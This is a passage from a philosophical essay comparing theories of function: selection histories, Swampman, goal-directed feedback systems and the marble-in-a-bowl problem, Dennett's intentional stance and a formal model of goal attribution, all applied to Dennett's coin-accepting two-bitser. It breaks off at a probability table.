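Neander's 1991 definition covers only the parts of organisms and is more exact about the kind of history that gives a part its function. A part's function is to do whatever parts of its type did that increased the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes responsible for the part. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives it helps. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to thump, because pumping is what made genes for hearts spread.

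Her definition depends on the part's type, and critics have suspected that it is circular. If Joe's damaged gland is a pineal gland because of its function, and has that function because it is a pineal gland, the theory explains neither fact. Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied in 2012 that biologists can first identify the line of descent by tracing how each gland inherited its form from earlier ones. They can then divide the line at the points where selection for some effect began or ended. Neither step requires them to know the function already. Someone with the factory's old drawings could do the same for coin acceptors.

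Millikan's first condition and Neander's definition both require reproduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson argued in 2011 for a looser notion of selection, which he calls "differential retention". It requires only that some items last and others don't, because of what they do. Connections in a single brain could then get functions through selection, even though they don't copy themselves.

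The looser notion, differential retention, brings back some of Wright's difficulties. It can exclude the man on the electrified pole, because his grip had no rivals that failed to last. But hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach because they resist the waves, and few people would say that pebbles are for resisting waves. Anyone who accepts differential retention therefore needs a further condition to exclude the pebbles. Still, a selection account needs something like differential retention to cover coin acceptors, since an owner may keep one device and throw out another without ordering a copy of either.

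### The first day in Panama

Dennett used Millikan's theory to decide whether the two-bitser, when it starts work in Panama, mistakes a quarter-balboa for a US quarter or correctly detects a balboa. He gave the device a counter, which stands at 1,435,792 after ten years of accepting US quarters. When someone then puts in a quarter-balboa, the device goes into the state that used to mean "US quarter here".

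According to Dennett, the device's function depends on how it came to be in Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect balboas, detecting balboas is its function, and its first acceptance is correct even if the new owners forgot to reset the counter. If it arrived by mistake or coincidence, its first acceptance means nothing. Once someone notices that it is useful and puts it to work, which may happen almost immediately, it detects balboas too. Two identical devices in neighbouring machines could therefore accept identical coins at the same moment while only one was detecting a balboa.

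Millikan's rough definition, taken strictly, supports neither verdict. The device that arrived by mistake still exists because earlier two-bitsers accepted US quarters, and a shipping error doesn't change that. Its function should still be to accept US quarters, so its first balboa is an error, where Dennett's verdict was "nothing". The device that the franchise holder chose was already ten years old, so his choice explains neither why the factory made it nor what anyone made it for. If he had ordered a new one from the factory, it could have derived its function from his order, but buying an old one seems to come too late to set its function.

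Wright's formula fits Dennett's verdict on the purchase better, because "there" can refer to a place. The device exists because two-bitsers accept US quarters, but it is in the Panamanian machine because it accepts balboas. On this reading it has both functions, and it isn't obvious that the newer one cancels the older. Garson's extension may also fit the verdict, if the buyer looked at several used devices and rejected the ones that couldn't detect balboas.

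The purchase also doesn't show whether selection or intention gives the device its function, since the buyer who selects a device for a job also intends it for that job. The two are separate in a third case. Suppose a company in Panama City fits fifty drinks machines with a job lot of used acceptors of different makes. It tests none of them, and it scraps the acceptor from any machine that loses money. After a year, all the remaining acceptors accept balboas. Nobody at the company has noticed this or thought about balboas; they only wanted to make a profit. If differential retention is enough to give a device a function, those acceptors are now for detecting balboas. A supporter of the intention view could say only that they are for making money.

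This also bears on Dennett's question of how long a track record a device needs before its function changes. Unlike a purchase, which has a date, the company's scrapping of acceptors went on for a year, and the survivors didn't stop being quarter detectors on any particular day.

### The first device of its kind

Preston accepts that the first can opener had no proper function. Artiga regards this as a reason to reject any theory that relies on selection alone. Gideon Sundback's first zip already had the function of joining two edges of cloth, and an earlier attempt that jammed presumably had it too.

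Derived functions allow Millikan to agree. She says something could be a can opener even if it doesn't work and resembles no earlier can opener. She recalls Christopher Robin, who has made a train brake with "a string sort of thing" and says it is a very good brake but hasn't worked yet. He is entitled to call it a brake, but calling it a very good one is funny.

Critics have attacked derived functions for this reason among others. Capraru points out that one could say without contradiction that the chameleon's mechanism has the function of hiding it, and does so by producing patterns, but that the patterns have no function. If so, the second part of Millikan's definition doesn't follow from the first, and she has joined two notions under one name. Artiga adds that an ordinary umbrella gets the function of keeping off rain twice, once from the umbrellas it copies and once from its maker's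 intention. Capraru's objection weakens Millikan's claim to have found a single phenomenon behind all talk of function, though neither objection shows that her theory gives a wrong answer about any umbrella or chameleon.

Some devices stay on the market without ever doing what they are for. Artiga cites Preston's example of bug zappers, which people buy to get rid of mosquitoes. Some evidence suggests that they kill few, and they may even increase the number nearby. If that is right, killing mosquitoes can't explain why manufacturers keep copying the device. The effect that explains it might be a satisfying crackle, or the owner's belief that something is being done. Few people would accept either as the function of a bug zapper, so here too Millikan must fall back on the maker's intention.

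Artiga's own theory treats intention and copying as two dimensions of one property. An effect F is a "paradigm" function of an artifact if people have reproduced artifacts of that type partly because those artifacts did F, and if someone with control over the artifact designs it, makes it or intends to use it for F. An effect that meets only one condition is a marginal function. Because of the control requirement, nobody can give the Eiffel Tower the function of a nest for giant birds just by thinking of it as one. Artiga requires reproduction but not competition between variants, because an umbrella would have the same function even if no other model had ever existed.

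The first four rows of this table are Artiga's examples, and the last two apply the theory to the two-bitser.

| Thing and effect | Copied because of the effect? | Intended for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer driving nails | Yes | Yes | Paradigm function |
| Amulet warding off the evil eye | No | Yes | Marginal function |
| Totem pole strengthening a group | Yes | No | Marginal function |
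| Rock blocking the wind | No | No | No function |
| Two-bitser accepting US quarters in America | Yes | Yes | Paradigm function |
| Used two-bitser bought to accept balboas | No | Yes | Marginal function |

The theory gives sensible results when a tool's makers and users agree on its purpose, but it is less helpful for the used two-bitser in Panama. Although the device still comes from a line that people copied because it accepted quarters, its new owner doesn't intend it for quarters. Accepting quarters is therefore now a marginal function too, and Artiga gives no rule for deciding which of the two marginal functions determines whether the next acceptance is a mistake.

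### Functions that lapse

Ostriches descend from birds that survived partly because their wings let them fly, so flight is among the causes of ostrich wings. Yet no biologist thinks an ostrich's wings are malfunctioning when it stays on the ground. A theory that bases function on history has to explain why this part of the history no longer counts.

Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in the 1990s that only recent selection counts towards a trait's function. Philip Kitcher had already described a case that poses a problem for this view. Natural selection long ago favoured a wing pattern that camouflages a population of moths. Recently a few moths with even better patterns appeared, but they all died for an unrelated reason, such as insecticide. The old pattern has therefore lasted through the recent period by accident rather than selection, yet it still seems to be for camouflage.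 Godfrey-Smith was prepared to say that if such cases are common, many statements about functions are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a less strict proposal by Peter Schwartz, on which a trait keeps its function during a period without variation as long as it is still useful.

It is also hard to say what counts as recent. Griffiths suggested that a trait loses its function once it has been useless for long enough that it should have begun to deteriorate, given the mutation rate and population size. Capraru objects that a useless trait may not deteriorate if its gene is linked to a useful one. He also sees no reason why a wing's function should depend on mutation rates.

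Capraru keeps the history but adds a goal. On his account, a thing has the function of causing an effect if the explanation of its origin makes it normal for the thing to cause that effect and thereby contribute to the "homestates" of its originators. A homestate is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points and despite disturbances, because the system adjusts to them. For a homing pigeon, being at its loft is a homestate. Being upright is not a homestate of a candle flame, because when the flame returns to upright after a gust of wind, the surrounding air pushes it back and the flame makes no adjustment. A thing's originators are whatever produced it through such adjustments, for example the animal that grew the organ, or the people who made or ordered the tool.

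This addition helps answer Wright's example of the electrified pole. Letting current through the man's body doesn't contribute to anything he tends towards, so it isn't the function of his grip. The addition also lets one thing have different functions for different originators. For the authorities, a bridge may be there to create trade, while for a politician it may be there to win votes.

But the goal clause doesn't explain how functions lapse, since flying contributed to the survival of the ostrich's ancestors as much as any other function did. Capraru explains this by distinguishing between causing and explaining. On his view, a trait loses a function as the relevant effect stops helping to explain the trait. The marriage of Franz Joseph's parents was among the causes of the First World War, because it led to the birth of an emperor who helped to start it, but it doesn't explain the war.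 He argues that ancient flights are likewise among the causes of today's ostrich wings but have become too remote to explain them.

This is a plausible description of what happens. Suppose the factory stopped selling the two-bitser in America and made it for Panama alone for thirty years. The first American orders would still be among the causes of this year's batch, but anyone explaining the batch would talk about balboas. But as Capraru admits, what explains a thing depends partly on what someone wants to know. A biologist who asks where ostriches came from does need to mention the flights of their distant ancestors. Capraru replies that nearer ancestors carry more weight in deciding what is normal now, but he doesn't say how quickly the weight declines. So he has not quite removed the problem he found in Griffiths, and his theory now depends partly on the interests of the person asking,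 which it was meant to do without.

### Swampman

The best-known objection to the view uses a creature with no history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Its heart pumps and its eyes guide it around obstacles, but no ancestor's heart or eyes explain why it has them, and no producer made them for a purpose.

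Millikan accepts that a thing with no history of selection has no functions. In her version of the thought experiment, randomly moving molecules happen to form a double of the reader. The double's heart does not have the function of circulating blood, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. Nothing in it could be defective, because no part of it is supposed to do anything. Many philosophers think that any theory with this result must be wrong. Theories that look only at a thing's present properties avoid the result, since the double has all the same present properties as the original.

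In reply, Millikan compares the double with fool's gold. The double has the marks by which people recognise purposes, just as fool's gold looks like gold, and it would deceive almost anyone. Litmus paper turning red is a reliable sign of acid, but turning litmus paper red isn't what makes something an acid. An animal's complicated structure is likewise only a sign of function, and it is a reliable one because in the actual world nothing so complicated comes about without the right sort of history.

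The philosopher David Papineau gives a related reply in defense of teleosemantics, which explains what mental states represent in terms of functions. As Demski reports in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Papineau compares the theory to the claim that water is H2O. We can imagine another chemical that behaves exactly like water, but that is no argument against water being H2O. Likewise, a theory about the actual world doesn't have to give an intuitive answer about a creature that has never existed.

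The comparison shows that Swampman alone can't refute the theory, but it doesn't establish that history is to function what H2O is to water. Chemists can explain what water does from its composition. But a cardiologist who examined Swampman could find a leaking valve and predict the effects of repairing it without knowing how he came to exist. If she called the valve defective, Millikan would have to say that she was wrong, even though her diagnosis and treatment would be the same as for anyone else.

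The discomfort may have more to do with thought than with function. If lightning struck a scrapyard and produced a perfect two-bitser, most people would probably be content to say that it isn't *for* anything until somebody puts it in a drinks machine. The same verdict is hard to accept about a duplicate that seems to be thinking. Millikan thinks people resist it because they assume that what they intend is simply present to their consciousness. Their evolutionary history plainly isn't, so they conclude that their intentions can't depend on it. She believes the assumption is false, and says that, as far as she knows, nobody has ever argued for it.

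### Optimised by history or by structure

Demski suggests that the dispute over Swampman comes from an ambiguity in the word "optimised". In his terms, a thing is historically optimised for a purpose if something, such as natural selection or a designer, actually shaped it for that purpose. It is structurally optimised if its structure is what one would expect had something shaped it for that purpose, so that assuming the purpose predicts its features well. Swampman is structurally optimised, because anyone who assumed that his eyes were for seeing could predict a great deal about them, but he has not been historically optimised for anything.

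If structure sets the standard, Swampman has thoughts about the world from his first moment. But the universe contains an enormous amount of gas, and its particles are constantly rearranging themselves, so somewhere, at some time, a patch of it will probably form the marks "1+1=2". If only structure matters, those marks mean something and are true. One objection is that assuming a purpose is a terrible way to predict what gas does. Demski answers that the assumption predicts this patch at this moment very well, and that we have to be able to judge things individually, though he isn't certain of that. A standard based on history rules out the marks, as Millikan rules out the scratches on her rock, but it also rules out Swampman's first thoughts.

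Demski is inclined to treat this as a choice between two usable notions. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, thinks that someone who chooses structure has given up teleosemantics. Demski grants that this is probably true of teleosemantics as philosophers have understood it. Diacoumis would rather deny meaning to the gas on the grounds that, unlike Swampman, it lacks mechanisms for producing and using representations.

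The disagreement over Swampman may also matter less than the example suggests. Demski points out that Swampman's brain would begin at once to correct his thoughts against what he saw, so even on the historical reading, his thoughts might soon acquire the meaning they lacked when he first appeared. This requires a theory that counts learning, as well as evolution, as a source of function.

The structural reading doesn't help with the two-bitser. Dennett remarks that nothing inside the device distinguishes it from one the Panamanian government had ordered specially to detect balboas. The hypotheses that it was shaped to accept US quarters and that it was shaped to accept quarter-balboas predict its sensors, settings and behaviour equally well. If one of them is right about what the device is for, the reason must lie outside its structure.

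## The view that present contribution to a goal sets the standard

On the third view of function, a part's function is what it now contributes to the system around it, and no other facts matter. A mechanic can often work out what an unfamiliar engine part is for by tracing what it does for the rest of the engine, without knowing who designed it or what became of earlier copies. On this view, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood from its first beat. A two-bitser that reached Panama by mistake and ended up in a drinks machine has the same function there as an identical one that somebody chose for the job.

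Any part contributes to many things, so supporters of the view have to say which contributions count. Most answer that a contribution counts if it helps the system reach its goal. They then need an account of goals that doesn't simply appeal to somebody's intentions.

### Goals from feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to give one by looking only at how an object's outputs depend on its inputs. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener's wartime work with Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that had to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

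Rosenblueth and colleagues count behaviour as purposeful if people can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. A clock was designed for a purpose, but its movement has no final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. They say a target-seeking torpedo differs because its purpose is intrinsic to the way it works. It corrects its course by negative feedback, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature.

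They suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but one of their examples counts against this. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for any signal from the frog to correct the strike on the way, yet the snake is plainly trying to catch the frog. Feedback also doesn't guarantee success. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, turn back too sharply, overshoot further on the other side and miss the light.

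Later philosophers, including Ernest Nagel, looked for signs of a goal that didn't depend on one kind of mechanism. Tugby's *Teleology* describes the two they used. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it adjusts to disturbances so that it still reaches that state. Nagel's test for a goal state G is to make a change to one component that would take the system out of G if nothing else changed. If other components then change in ways that keep or restore G, the system is directed towards G. Both signs come in degrees, since some systems can make up for more kinds of disturbance than others.

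The system that controls the water in a mammal's blood shows both signs. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. Both change their rates when the animal drinks or sweats, so the blood stays at about 90 per cent water.

The goal of a system that fails is harder to identify. A homing missile that chases a decoy never reaches the aircraft, though most people would say the aircraft was its target. What it would have done without the decoy doesn't determine its goal, because it would also have chased a decoy on any other day, so its behaviour fits the goal "hit whatever the sensor can't tell from an aircraft" just as well. If that was its goal, it succeeded, as the two-bitser did when its goal was to accept anything of a quarter's size and weight. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night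 while his parents sleep through it. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and since he got none of them, his behaviour alone doesn't determine which was his goal.

### What a part does for the whole

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) set goals aside and asked what scientists explain by talking about functions. He thought most philosophers were wrong to answer that they explain why a part is there. The contractile vacuole, a small structure in some single-celled organisms, gets rid of excess water in species that live in fresh water. It also occurs in marine species, which have the opposite problem. Cummins concluded that getting rid of water explains how the freshwater organism avoids bursting, but can't explain why the structure is there. A supporter of the selection view could reply that the marine species inherited it from ancestors that needed it.

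For Cummins, then, a function statement belongs to an explanation of how a system manages to do something. A part has the function of doing F in a system, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if and only if:

1. the part can do F in that system; and
2. the analysis gives an appropriate and adequate explanation of the system's capacity to do G, partly by appealing to the part's capacity to do F.

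His clearest example is an assembly line. A worker can do many things, but his function is whichever of them helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be his function for another. Likewise, when we explain how a drinks machine sells drinks only to people who pay, the two-bitser's function is to tell coins from other discs.

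One worry is that this view counts too many effects as functions. For example, the circulatory system makes a throbbing noise, and the beating of the heart explains why the noise throbs. Cummins replies that this analysis is hardly worth giving, since it explains a noise by a noise. An analysis is more valuable when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the organisation of the parts explains most of the whole's capacity. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

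His reply deals with the heart's noise but not with harmful effects. Oncogenes can cause cancer, and an analysis of how a tumour grows could meet all of Cummins's standards, yet few people would say that oncogenes are *for* causing tumours. Cummins can answer that they have this function only relative to the tumour's growth, without implying that the growth is good. But biologists also speak of what a part is for without choosing a capacity to analyse. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that explanations of how bodies work use both a minimal notion of function and a notion of normal function, and that neither is the one Cummins originally defined.

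### Which contributions count

The philosopher Christopher Boorse accepted that functions are causal contributions but added that they must contribute to a goal. In his 1976 definition, as Tugby quotes it, a thing performs a function at a given time if what it is doing then contributes causally to the goal of a goal-directed system. Oncogenes don't contribute to an organism's survival, so causing tumours isn't their function. A pocketbook that stops a bullet has *performed* the function of protecting the soldier who carried it, but it doesn't *have* that function because it doesn't regularly stop bullets.

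One effect may serve the goals of several systems. A bird that eats insects keeps itself alive, helps its species and its genes to survive, and keeps the insect population stable. So anyone who states the function of the bird's insect-eating must have one of these systems in mind. William Wimsatt pointed out in 1972 that function statements in general depend on a system, an environment and a purpose, which people usually leave unstated because everyone would assume the same ones. For example, someone who says that the heart is for pumping blood doesn't need to add "in a living animal, under ordinary conditions, for the purpose of keeping it alive".

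Boorse takes the purpose of a device like the two-bitser from the goals of the people using it. His account therefore comes close to the view that users set the standard, but he requires more than a user's belief. If bug zappers don't reduce the number of mosquitoes, they don't perform that function, even if their owners want them to.

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, keep the goals but don't define them by feedback. They list four goals that organisms must pursue if their populations are to continue: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A trait has a function if traits of its type contribute to these goals regularly and at appropriate rates. The regularity requirement excludes lucky benefits. Suppose a headache sends someone out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys his office. The headache saved his life, but saving lives isn't a function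 of headaches. But a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar can have a function at once, before natural selection has favoured it.

One could ask why these four goals belong on the list. The organisational account, which Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set out in 2009, gives a reason for including survival at least. An organism and its parts depend on each other. The heart pumps blood to every tissue, including its own muscle, and it would die if the body did. On this account, a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the system that maintains it. The system has to stay within certain limits to exist, so nobody has to choose survival as its goal.

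The self-maintenance account is more principled than a list, but it covers less. In some species of salmon, reproduction kills the parents. Cummins used this example against the idea that functions always promote an individual's health. The self-maintenance account also has trouble with it, unless the system includes more than one generation. The account also explains little about devices. A coin acceptor doesn't maintain itself. At most, it is part of a drinks business that pays for repairs out of its takings. Its function is then to help keep the business going, so accepting an occasional slug hardly matters.

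### A thermostat that wears out its relay

Wimsatt's hidden places matter when a part serves one goal and harms another. For example, a thermostat may control a heater through a relay, an electrical switch that wears slightly each time it operates. Suppose the room warms by 6 °C an hour when the heater is on and cools by 3 °C an hour when it is off, and the relay lasts for 100,000 on-off cycles. These figures are invented and ignore the lag that makes a real room's temperature drift past the switching points.

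The switching band is the gap between the temperatures at which the heater turns on and off. If the band is *w* degrees wide, the room takes *w*/6 hours to warm across it and *w*/3 hours to cool back. A full cycle lasts *w*/2 hours, so there are 48/*w* cycles a day.

| Switching band | Room temperature | Cycles a day | Life of relay with daily heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 19 to 21 °C | 24 | 11.4 years |
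| 1 °C | 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 48 | 5.7 years |
| 0.2 °C | 19.9 to 20.1 °C | 240 | 1.1 years |

The narrowest band requires a very sensitive sensor, which helps a tenant who wants a steady temperature but hinders a landlord who wants ten years without a repair.

The harm also depends on the environment. If the landlord insulates the room so that it loses only 0.3 °C an hour, the same heater warms it by 8.7 °C an hour. With the same sensor and the 0.2-degree band, the relay then goes through about 35 cycles a day instead of 240 and lasts nearly eight years.

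On Cummins's account, the sensor's function is to detect small changes in temperature if someone is explaining how the thermostat keeps the room steady, but to make the relays switch often if an engineer is explaining why they fail so soon. Boorse can reject the second function, because nobody has the goal of wearing out relays. But the tenant and the landlord have conflicting goals. If feedback determines the thermostat's goal, the tenant's goal prevails, because the thermostat responds to temperature but not to wear. Yet it would be odd if the landlord's goal were irrelevant to whether the thermostat he paid for is a success.

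Dong and Piccinini discuss a similar conflict in the body. During hard exercise, blood goes to the muscles and digestion slows down. They don't count the slow digestion as a malfunction, because it suits the organism's goals in that situation. In this case, a single organism has an interest in how the trade-off turns out. The thermostat has no goal of its own that could settle how wide the band should be, though the tenant and the landlord can bargain over it.

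### Whether a broken part still has a function

The jammed two-bitser is a problem for Cummins's definition, as it was for Wright's formula, because the definition requires that the part *can* do the thing in question. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (Conley 2023) reports that philosophers almost universally believe accounts like this leave no room for malfunction.

Boorse accepts part of the objection. He says a can opener that can't open cans has the *typical* or *intended* function of opening them, but doesn't simply have that function. He decides what is typical by looking at other things of the same type. A diseased heart is defective, unlike a wooden spoon, because hearts typically pump blood and spoons don't.

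Critics object that if an epidemic stopped most hearts, a stopped heart would be typical but surely still defective. Boorse replies that the comparison should cover a longer period. If the whole earth went dark for two days, he says, nobody would conclude that seeing was no longer a normal function of the eye. Tugby reports that the period Boorse has in mind seems to lie somewhere between two lifetimes and a thousand years. This gives the right answer about the epidemic, but only because past hearts now help determine what present hearts are for. The reply therefore gives up the claim that only the present matters, though it doesn't quite turn Boorse's account into a selection view, since the past hearts need not explain why the present ones exist.

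A statistical standard also counts lucky effects as functions if they are common enough. If most people wore spectacles, holding them up would become a normal function of the nose. Boorse accepts this and compares the case to sea turtles, which use their flippers to dig holes for their eggs. Digging seems to be a function of the flippers now, even if they didn't evolve for it. The turtle example supports his view well, but most people will probably still resist the conclusion about noses.

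Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, defines function without appealing to history or types. He avoids types because he thinks nobody has answered the charge of circularity that critics brought against Neander. On his account, an organ has the function of doing F if doing F *would* contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. To make this precise, he compares possible situations, other than the actual one, in which the organ does F. The organ has the function if some situation in which doing F helps is relatively close to the actual one, and closer than every situation in which doing F doesn't help. A stopped heart therefore still has the function of pumping blood, and so does Swampman's heart, because pumping would help the organism.

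The definition is about fitness, but we can adapt it to the two-bitser by replacing fitness with the owner's takings. The jammed device has the function of accepting quarters because, if someone cleared the chute, it would accept them and the takings would rise. A brick in the same place would also raise the takings if it accepted quarters, but that possibility is too remote to count. In a similar example from Nanay, wiggling one's ears would be very useful if it killed every approaching predator, but that isn't what ears are for. He concedes that how close a possibility must be depends on what someone is trying to explain, so his account doesn't need history but still depends partly on the interests of the person asking.

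Conley answers the objection more directly, by asking what "can" means. A doctor may say that a failing heart can't pump efficiently and also that it can with medicine and surgery. The two statements are consistent because they refer to different conditions. The heart has the function because it can pump efficiently under *some* conditions, but it is dysfunctional because it can't do so under normal ones. This difference also helps explain how the whole system behaves. If the heart needs medicine to pump efficiently, the circulatory system needs medicine to carry oxygen efficiently.

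The jammed two-bitser fits this account well. It can accept quarters if someone clears the chute, and until someone does, the drinks machine can't sell drinks for quarters. But the account depends on which interventions count. With enough new parts, a mechanic could make an empty metal box accept quarters, but the box isn't a broken coin acceptor. De Ridder had the same trouble deciding which changes to a telephone count as interference. The two-bitser needs a smaller intervention than the box does, but it isn't clear how small an intervention must be to count.

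### The marble in the bowl

If someone pushes a marble resting in a bowl, the marble rolls back to the bottom. It does so from any side and after pushes of different strengths, so it is both plastic and persistent. Yet hardly anyone thinks that the marble has the goal of being at the bottom. Bedau points out that countless other things, including pendulums, also settle into a state of balance.

One could accept that it has this goal, though to a very low degree. Tugby is sympathetic to this reply, noting that a marble outside the bowl won't roll back in. Nagel rejected it because nearly every process would then have a goal, and calling something goal-directed would no longer distinguish it from other things. Bedau adds that defective systems would have the wrong goals. If a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too low, the thermostat will persistently hold a room at 22 °C when the dial is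 set to 20 °C. By the tests of plasticity and persistence, its goal is 22 °C and it achieves that goal.

Whether the marble has feedback depends on how strictly one uses the word. In an ordinary round bowl, the further the marble is from the bottom, the more strongly it tends to roll back, so the size of the error controls the correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues could still exclude the marble, because they require an object to supply the energy for its own behaviour, and the marble moves only because someone pushed it. But that requirement isn't enough by itself, because one of Bedau's pendulums, a steel bob swinging above a battery-powered electromagnet, meets it and seems to have no more of a goal than the marble. A stricter definition, which the thermostat meets and the marble doesn't, would require a sensor that detects the error and controls a separate source of energy.

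Nagel's own solution was to require that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms spreads as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau tries six ways of making conditions like this precise and argues that each fails.

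| Condition added to plasticity and persistence | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail it, because each responds only to the blood |
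| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most systems with real goals fail it, because their corrections match the disturbances |
| They are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates | The marble meets it, because it stops returning if someone shatters the bowl |
| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A pendulum can meet it if its length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

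Bedau argues that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nothing, not because the system is too simple. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to test whether a surface is steady. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but in his view it now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal, because its movement benefits the creature or the people.

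In Bedau's sense, a thing can benefit from something only if it has interests of its own. A plant is better off with water, whatever anyone thinks of it. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to keep going, but water isn't good for it. If Bedau is right, nobody can define goal-directedness purely in terms of forces, variables and feedback. Scientists may still be able to study goals, since people can observe whether water makes a plant healthier.

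But when the marble in Bedau's examples becomes an organ or an instrument, it starts to benefit someone and also becomes part of a larger system that already has goals. Bedau replies that being part of a larger system isn't enough, since a solar system could contain something like the marble without having any goal. But since a solar system has no goals for the marble to contribute to, the example doesn't show that benefit makes the difference.

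A system may have a goal even when reaching it benefits no one. A thermostat in an abandoned house goes on correcting the temperature when nobody is left to benefit. A smoker searching for a cigarette has a goal, though reaching it is bad for him. Bedau could say that the cigarette has some value for the smoker because he wants it. But if wanting something is enough to give it value, defining goals in terms of value adds little to the idea that a goal is something somebody wants.

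## The view that an observer's description sets the standard

A thermostat in an abandoned house benefits nobody, but a passer-by who assumes it is trying to keep the house at 20 °C can predict when the heater will come on. On the fourth view of function, this is enough for the thermostat to have that goal. Goals are part of useful descriptions of things, and a device succeeds or fails relative to a description that somebody adopts. The designer's plans, the device's ancestry and its present effects may help an observer find a good description, but none of them makes one description the true one.

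### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three stances, or strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his description of it as "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences". An engineer could use the expansion of the metal in a thermostat's sensor and the strength of the spring in its switch to predict what it will do. The method works for anything in principle, but the engineer would have to start again for a thermostat with an electronic sensor.

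Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Anyone who knows that the box on the wall is a thermostat can predict that turning up the dial will turn on the heater, without knowing what is inside. This takes much less work than the physical stance but is riskier, because the thermostat may be broken. If its contacts have welded together, the prediction fails, and a repairer has to go back to the physical stance to find out why.

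An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, decides what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. If a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 °C and "believes" it is at 18 °C, the observer predicts that it will turn on the heater. The stance adds little for a thermostat, which is easy to predict anyway, but it helps a great deal with a chess program, because a player who can't follow the code can still expect the program to take an undefended queen.

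Dennett thinks there is nothing more to discover about a thing's purpose than what we can learn by taking the intentional stance. A history of selection can favour one interpretation, as it did for the two-bitser in Panama, but where the evidence supports two interpretations equally well, he denies that either is the right one.

*Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a written conversation between the researchers Ramana Kumar, Steve Petersen and John Wentworth, uses the evolution of wings as an example. The first wings may have helped animals to balance or to gather seeds, and only later to glide. As Petersen reads Dennett, there was no moment at which they became wings for gliding. Some descriptions are still better than others, because an observer will predict more by taking the wings as a sign that the animal might glide than that it needs to fit into small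 spaces.

### A formal model of goals and beliefs

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) turn part of Dennett's idea into mathematics. They imagine a theorist who wants to know every goal that a system, perhaps a robot somebody else built, could be pursuing. At each time step, the system takes in a sensor value and produces an action. Its *policy*, π, specifies the probability of each action given everything the system took in and did at earlier steps. The theorist knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise.

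The theorist then describes a *teleo-environment*, ε, which takes in the system's actions and produces sensor values. At each step it also produces one of two signals, ⊤ for success or ⊥ for nothing. The signal ⊥ means only that success did not occur at that step, not that the system failed. The system receives neither signal, so it may never detect whether it has succeeded.

The goal is always to achieve success at least once. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the mathematical companion to that paper, define the chance of this as a sum:

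*P*(π, ε) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …

Here *p*ₙ is the probability that the first success comes at step *n*. A policy is optimal for ε if no other policy has a higher value of *P*. If the system's policy is optimal for ε, then ε is a *permissible* attribution, because the system's behaviour is consistent with the claim that it believes it is in ε and is doing the best it can there.

The teleo-environment combines what the system supposedly believes with what it supposedly wants, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. A theorist who changes the supposed beliefs can therefore change the supposed wants to match, or the reverse. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a system's goal from its behaviour, usually treats the environment as known and infers only the goal.

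### One coin and two goals

The model can describe a coin acceptor that handles a single disc. Since the device and its environment produce their outputs at the same time, the trial takes three steps. First, the sensors report whether the disc matches a US quarter in size, weight and metal. Next, the device accepts or rejects the disc. Finally, the environment signals success if the decision was right, and after that no success is possible. The device's policy is to accept the disc only if it matches.

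Suppose the theorist assumes that every matching disc is a US quarter, and that the goal is to accept quarters and reject everything else. The policy is certain to succeed, so the attribution is permissible. The theorist could equally assume that every matching disc is a quarter-balboa and that the goal is to accept quarter-balboas. The two descriptions are identical in the model, because a teleo-environment contains only sensor values and success signals, not the names of coins, and accepting a matching disc leads to success under both.

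The descriptions give different results when both coins are in circulation. Suppose that nine in ten matching discs are US quarters and the rest are quarter-balboas, and that a wrong acceptance is as bad as a wrong rejection. The table gives the chance of success with a matching disc.

| Matching discs | Goal | If the device accepts | If it rejects | Best choice |
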